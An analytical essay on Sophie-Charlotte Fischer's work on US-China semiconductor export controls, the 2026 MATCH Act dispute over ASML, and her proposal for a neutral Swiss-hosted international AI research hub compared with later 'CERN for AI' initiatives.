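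This loosened the controls, although the most advanced chips remained banned. Selling an older chip while withholding the newest ones looks much like the policy of staying a few generations ahead, which Fischer thought Washington had abandoned. Her chapter also treats Washington as more united than it was in 2026. According to Caputo and Curi's sources, Trump approved action against suspected chip smuggling three times that year, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it. The department denied that the treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick over the delay.

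Fischer was more accurate about how the United States would treat its allies. She thought a Republican president, possibly Trump, might return to coercion. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The pressure did return, but it came from both parties, so the president's party did not predict it well.

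The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch controls do. Stanciuc notes that China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice by late June to discuss the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The bill was still a proposal in early December.

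Fischer had also warned that the EU, which stood aside from the Dutch-American talks in 2023, could remain sidelined while its members made separate deals with Washington. By 2026 it was more involved. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November 2026. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister was considering countermeasures with the EU if the bill passed. The Dutch want the EU's support but insist that export controls are a national decision.

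### Can Washington simply insist?

The events of 2022 and 2023 are the best evidence against Fischer's emphasis on persuasion. The Biden administration imposed controls first and had an agreement in principle with its allies about three months later. If it had waited for them, the talks might have gone on much longer. CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* notes that the US government can impose controls quickly and alone, while differences between EU and US governance make it hard for the two to align. Earlier pressure also worked, as the first Trump administration lobbied the Dutch over EUV machines and ASML has never shipped one to China.

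This view also has a theory behind it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons, describes political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's argument that American control of key points in technology and finance lets Washington coerce others. Even the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which opposed controls on clean energy, names semiconductors as a field where the United States can act alone.

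Fischer's answer depends on the words "in the long run". Three years after the agreement, ASML still earned a large part of its revenue in China, and Congress was still trying to stop sales and repairs that the Dutch government allowed. A supporter of the MATCH Act could fairly say that this resulted from letting allies set their own terms, since the United States had to accept milder Dutch controls to get the Netherlands to agree.

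But pressuring allies also has risks. ECIPE's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation and Global Trade* argues that unilateral controls may be effective at first but later push foreign companies to find alternatives to American components, as Fischer had warned. Dallas (2024) adds that choke points work only if the supply chain is linear and China needs the final product, so officials may overestimate their power. The evidence so far suggests that pressure can win a first agreement, but no one knows yet whether it can sustain strict controls for a decade. The MATCH Act would be a much harder test than anything the allies faced in 2023.

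### Do the controls build up China's industry?

Another objection is that export controls help China's own toolmakers, even if every ally joins in. A Chinese chipmaker has little reason to risk buying a worse domestic machine while it can buy Dutch ones. Once it can't, it buys from domestic toolmakers, who gain money and experience. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reports. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued that selling older chips to China would keep it dependent on the United States. China's plan for 2026–30 puts technological self-reliance at its centre, according to Pearls and Irritations' *As Trump visits China, Beijing is reshaping the global technology race*.

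Both men had products to sell, and China wanted to make its own advanced chips before the controls began. Fischer's 2018 analysis, published more than four years before October 2022, described the Chinese government already funding a chip meant to outperform Nvidia's. The applications to sell 3.4 million American chips also suggest that Chinese companies could not yet get enough good chips at home. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials feared in June 2026 that some Chinese companies had obtained banned Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, through foreign subsidiaries. If they did, it was probably because Chinese chips were not as good.

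This is evidence that the controls still hurt, but they could also speed up Chinese toolmaking over ten or fifteen years. Fischer says little about that possibility. She notes that China had failed to make the most advanced equipment despite decades of effort and heavy investment, but for most of that time its chipmakers could buy foreign machines. Allied support, which she considers essential for lasting controls, would also give Chinese chipmakers the strongest reason to buy Chinese machines. An alliance could delay China for longer than the United States could alone, but it might not stop China's progress.

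## Switzerland's choices and a neutral AI research hub

A small country can do little to stop the United States and China from using technology against each other, although its companies and universities depend on both. Fischer has written several pieces on what Switzerland could do. In the boldest, a CSS paper, Fischer and Wenger (March 2019) propose that Switzerland help found and host an international centre for basic AI research, open in principle to every state.

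### The 2019 proposal

Fischer and Wenger argue that large technology firms, mainly American and Chinese, attract the best AI researchers because they have the computing power, data and money the research needs. Universities and smaller companies fall behind. Governments treat AI as a strategic resource, so they pay for research, form partnerships with technology companies and try to keep the results from rivals. A country without leading AI companies could come to depend economically on a few foreign firms and politically on the decisions of other governments.

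The technology was also immature. In a shorter version for Diplomatic Courier in June 2019, they add that machine learning systems could still cause accidents their designers had not foreseen. Competition increases this risk, because companies or governments that expect a lasting advantage from using a technology first have a reason to release it too early, even if they are wrong about the advantage.

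Fischer and Wenger propose science diplomacy as a remedy, which means using scientific cooperation to serve international relations and using diplomacy to enable that cooperation. When researchers from rival countries work together, they share methods and standards and form personal ties. Their examples are the International Space Station and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. AI seemed well suited to this because its researchers came from many countries, published openly and had criticised governments for trying to limit exchange.

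The hub would have four functions:

- It would do basic research with a wide range of methods, including alternatives to deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances.
- It would study technical and social risks, such as unsafe systems and automated decisions that nobody can explain, with help from the humanities and social sciences.
- Its researchers would advise the bodies that set international norms for AI, so that a few powerful countries or companies could not write them alone.
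- It would train master's and doctoral students, who would take what they had learned to later employers.

Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to start the project. They wanted the founders to come from several regions, since other countries might stay away from a hub that looked like one region's attempt to get ahead. Members would contribute according to their means, partly in kind if they wished, and would share the results and the computers. The hub could have a link to the UN similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs its own affairs but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

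The case for Switzerland as host is partly political. The country is neutral, stable and outside the EU, hosts UN bodies, and had worked to keep military research out of CERN. It also has a strong research base in ETH Zurich, EPFL, start-ups and large technology companies, and its high standard of living would help with recruitment. The hub would benefit Switzerland by bringing in researchers and giving the country more say over global norms.

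Fischer and Wenger acknowledged that others had already suggested an international AI research platform, for instance at the AI for Good Summit. They wanted to sketch one version and start a public debate. They gave no budget, no estimate of the computing power required and no rules for handling sensitive results.

### What the federal government took up

Officials in Bern read the hub paper. The Swiss defence ministry (VBS) and the foreign ministry jointly led work on a federal report of December 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Cybersicherheit und Sicherheitspolitik* (AI in cybersecurity and security policy). The officials drew on an unpublished CSS study from April 2019 and list the hub paper and Fischer's 2018 analysis of China among that study's sources.

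They also cite the hub paper. In their recommendations, they write that Switzerland has an opportunity to develop science diplomacy on AI and that linking science with diplomacy could be a promising instrument. This wording is very close to Fischer and Wenger's, so there is good evidence that the paper influenced how officials described Switzerland's options.

There is no such evidence for the hub itself. The officials did not recommend building one. They wanted to develop the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training institute, as a place for international exchange, and suggested a national facility for testing AI algorithms.

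In October 2019 the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus (2019) proposed a cheaper institution, an "IPCC for AI", named after the UN's climate panel. Scientists nominated by governments would assess research and report regularly, and Switzerland would promote Geneva as a neutral place for digital governance. Such a panel needs no supercomputer and need not compete with Google for staff. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 is much closer to this model than to a shared laboratory.

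### Politics inside the laboratory

Fischer and Wenger wrote their next joint work, *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security* (2021), for scholars. In this Swiss Political Science Review article, they argue that people who study AI's link to power and security should borrow from science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society affect one another. Security scholars often treat AI as a resource that states compete for, as Fischer herself does in much of her work on the United States and China, so they can miss the part that engineers, companies and everyday working practices play.

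The article introduces two concepts. One is "the micro-politics of design and development", which draws attention to the decisions people make while building a system. A team developing face recognition for border guards, for example, has to choose training photographs and decide how many false matches to accept. Those choices affect travellers long before a parliament debates the software.

The other concept is co-production, which in science and technology studies usually means that technology and social order shape each other. Border laws influence what the software team builds, and once guards have the software, it may change what they and the public expect of border control. Fischer and Wenger then apply both concepts to Switzerland to show what traditional approaches overlook. Switzerland suits this purpose because a study of great-power rivalry would have little reason to mention it,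 despite its laboratories.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a good example of what they had in mind, because a company's decisions about what its model should refuse to do became a national security issue. But a single government order that year also led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, which shows the limits of looking mainly at laboratories. The article also strengthens the case for the hub. If designers make political choices, it matters who employs them, and an international laboratory could make some of those choices differently from a company.

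### Between two technology spheres

By September 2022 Fischer was a senior researcher in CSS's team for Swiss and Euro-Atlantic security. That month she examined what the partial separation of the American and Chinese technology sectors meant for Switzerland in *US-China “Tech Decoupling”* (Fischer, 2022). She thought the separation was already under way but would be expensive for both sides. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated that losing the Chinese market would cost the American chip industry up to $124 billion in output.

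Switzerland is exposed to the rivalry between the United States and China because it depends on exports and buys technology from both countries. Fischer expected it to face growing pressure to choose between an American and a Chinese sphere. She considered such a choice neither desirable nor feasible, and she also advised against trying to duplicate supply chains at home.

She recommended that the government first decide which technologies were strategically important, then look for weak points in their supply chains. She also advised it to keep investing in universities and start-ups, and said these institutions should teach their staff to recognise illicit attempts to obtain know-how. Foreign, economic, science and security officials would have to work together because the problem involved more than one ministry.

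The list of strategic technologies is the most practical of these ideas, but her definition is very broad. It covers advanced technologies that are key to Swiss security, and she counts prosperity and values as part of security. Almost any successful export industry could qualify, and she names no candidates. A government that wanted to use the list would need a stricter test, such as how long the country could manage without a product and how many suppliers could provide a replacement.

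Federal policy has since moved in a similar direction. A strategy from the State Secretariat for Security Policy (SEPOS) includes measures to monitor supplies more extensively, understand dependencies better and reduce them in critical technologies. No source shows that Fischer's paper influenced these measures, and many governments reached similar conclusions after the pandemic.

Fischer returned to the subject in a 2023 CSS study, written with Michiel Foulon and Julian Kamasa, on US-China interdependence and its implications for Switzerland. In *Chips Supply Chain*, Merle (2024), another CSS researcher, argued that the American and Chinese chip industries were separating only slowly because companies on both sides still needed each other. This gives Switzerland more time than an abrupt separation would. Merle also found that chips make up less than one percent of Swiss trade and that the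 country's strength is research. Switzerland therefore has much more to lose as a buyer of chips than as a seller.

The government has avoided large subsidies. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland puts smaller sums into scientific research, while the United States, China and others spend billions on chip manufacturing. In June 2024, according to Merle, members of parliament nevertheless backed a motion that would require the government to draw up a chip strategy.

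### A technology intermediary

Fischer's most distinctive advice in 2022 was that Switzerland should become a "tech intermediary" that starts and hosts joint projects with American and Chinese participants. The projects would address problems that worry both countries, such as food insecurity, water shortages and the need for renewable energy. This proposal is more modest than the hub. A project on drought-resistant farming raises fewer military concerns than basic AI research, and it does not need the world's best computer scientists.

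RISC-V is an example of a technology with a neutral home. It is an open standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out, and anyone can use it without buying a licence. Merle writes that the foundation behind it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because of geopolitical tension, and that Chinese companies such as Huawei increasingly use the standard. Swissinfo's *How Switzerland could shape the chip industry’s power balance* presents RISC-V as a way to keep a few countries and companies from dominating hardware.

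After the foundation moved to neutral Switzerland, the American government remained interested in RISC-V, and by early 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly examining China's use of it. American engineers and companies that contribute to the standard are still subject to American law, wherever the foundation is registered. A Swiss intermediary can give both sides a place to work, but it cannot protect them from restrictions imposed by their own governments.

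### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which showed how vulnerable Switzerland was as a buyer of advanced AI chips. According to Swissinfo, the rule narrowed the list of countries that can import them. Eighteen allies and partners, including Germany, France and Italy, could go on buying them largely as before. Switzerland was in a large middle group of countries that could each import roughly 50,000 chips up to 2027, and more only with special approval. Small orders did not count towards the limit.

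Neutrality does not explain the decision well. Ireland is also militarily neutral and was among the eighteen, while Poland, a NATO member, was not. But the rule did reward alignment. A government could double its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security, so one that declined to choose a side would have kept the lower limit.

This supports Fischer's view that decoupling would affect Switzerland and that the country should know its weak points in advance. It also shows a gap in her advice. She wrote mostly about disruption from the two rivals' measures against each other, whereas this rule limited sales to Switzerland directly. A supply chain review would have identified the dependence on American AI chips, but no other supplier could have replaced them, so diplomacy in Washington was the only quick remedy.

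The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so the limits never took effect. The withdrawal benefited Swiss buyers, but Switzerland had no more control over it than over the rule.

### Could a neutral hub work?

Computing power is the most obvious difficulty. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European "CERN for AI" with a budget of €35 billion over three years, so that it can afford competitive computers. Even at €100,000 per chip, including buildings and electricity, that would pay for 350,000 chips, seven times as many as the Diffusion Rule would have let Switzerland import without special approval. Fischer and Wenger's view that members could jointly build what none could afford alone is plausible, but a coalition of mostly small countries would struggle to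 raise €35 billion.

The cost depends on what the hub is for. It needs the most powerful computers only if it trains models as good as those of the leading companies. Studying risks, advising on norms and teaching students are much cheaper, and researchers can do a lot of safety work on models that others have released. Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026* similarly argues that Switzerland may not win a race for computing power and would do better to build on its local institutions and tradition of neutrality. A smaller hub would be easier to fund but would do less to reduce the companies' lead, which was one of the main reasons for proposing a hub.

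Shared research also creates a security problem. CERN is an imperfect model because particle physics has few direct military uses, whereas a better image-recognition method could help a missile designer as well as a hospital. Fischer herself described in 2018 how close Chinese technology companies were to the military, so an American official could reasonably ask why the United States should support research that the Chinese army might use.

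The best answer is that the hub would do basic research, which AI scientists often publish anyway. But this doesn't address the hub's computing infrastructure, which Fischer and Wenger wanted members to share. American officials have become wary of such sharing, and US rules now restrict remote access to advanced American chips. A hub that let Chinese researchers use these chips from Beijing could easily fall under those rules.

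Swiss universities are also becoming more cautious. In a report on "knowledge security", their umbrella organisation, swissuniversities (2025), describes a fundamental tension between openness and security and makes recommendations for Switzerland. The universities have a lot at stake. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, counted 3,599 Chinese students in Switzerland in 2025/26, including 1,463 doctoral students. An open hub would face the same tension on a larger scale, with governments as members.

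Switzerland's neutrality is also disputed. The country adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. That August, a month before Fischer recommended that Switzerland act as an intermediary, Moscow refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying it was no longer neutral. CERN, the laboratory that Fischer and Wenger took as a model, could not keep politics out and ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war.

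However, Fischer meant the intermediary to serve the United States and China, and both still use Switzerland as a meeting place. Their negotiators held trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, the same week that Washington announced the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. But running a laboratory for decades is much harder than hosting a weekend of talks, because the hub would have to survive every crisis between its members, including any over Taiwan.

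### "CERN for AI" and the Swiss initiatives

Many later proposals also take CERN as their model. In February 2020, Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reported that the European Commission wanted a "lighthouse centre" because no European centre was large enough to compete. Some researchers doubted that a single organisation could deal with all of AI's challenges. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) later argued for a multilateral AI research institute. Europe's science academies recommended an institute that would give scientists fair access to large computers and study the ethical and legal questions of using AI in research, according to SCNAT's *European institute for AI in science, recommend European science academies*.

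The Centre for Future Generations has worked out its version in more detail than Fischer and Wenger did. The laboratory's researchers would work in one place, with up to five separate computing centres. Private companies could contribute money after strict screening, and like-minded countries outside the EU could join. The laboratory would be open where that is responsible and secret where necessary. This plan deals with much of the security problem and gives Europe a stronger position in the AI race. But by limiting membership to like-minded countries, it gives up Fischer and Wenger's main aim, which was to make the race less dangerous through cooperation between rivals.

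The EU has started on a smaller scale with RAISE, a planned resource for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations believes that, with the right design, RAISE could become the research hub the Centre has proposed. These similarities are not evidence that Fischer and Wenger influenced anyone in Brussels, since the idea was already circulating before March 2019.

Switzerland already has several parts of a neutral AI research hub. ETH Zurich opened an interdisciplinary AI centre with about 29 professorships in October 2020, according to ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020). ETH and EPFL later launched the Swiss AI Initiative to develop transparent and reliable AI. It uses the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which has more than 10,000 graphics processors, according to Cyber Valley's *ETH Zurich launches joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. The two universities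 also founded a Swiss National AI Institute to give research, education and innovation "a national perspective", according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. These projects cover research, risks and training, but they have no foreign governments as members.

The existing body most similar to the proposed hub is the International Computation and AI Network, which the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH, EPFL and foreign partners launched in Davos in January 2024. It aims to give researchers in poorer regions access to computing power for projects that serve the UN's development goals. Fischer and Wenger had wanted their hub to support such projects too, and to have branches in other parts of the world. But the network connects research institutions, so it is easier to set up than an organisation of states but leaves out the rival governments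 that the hub was meant to bring together.
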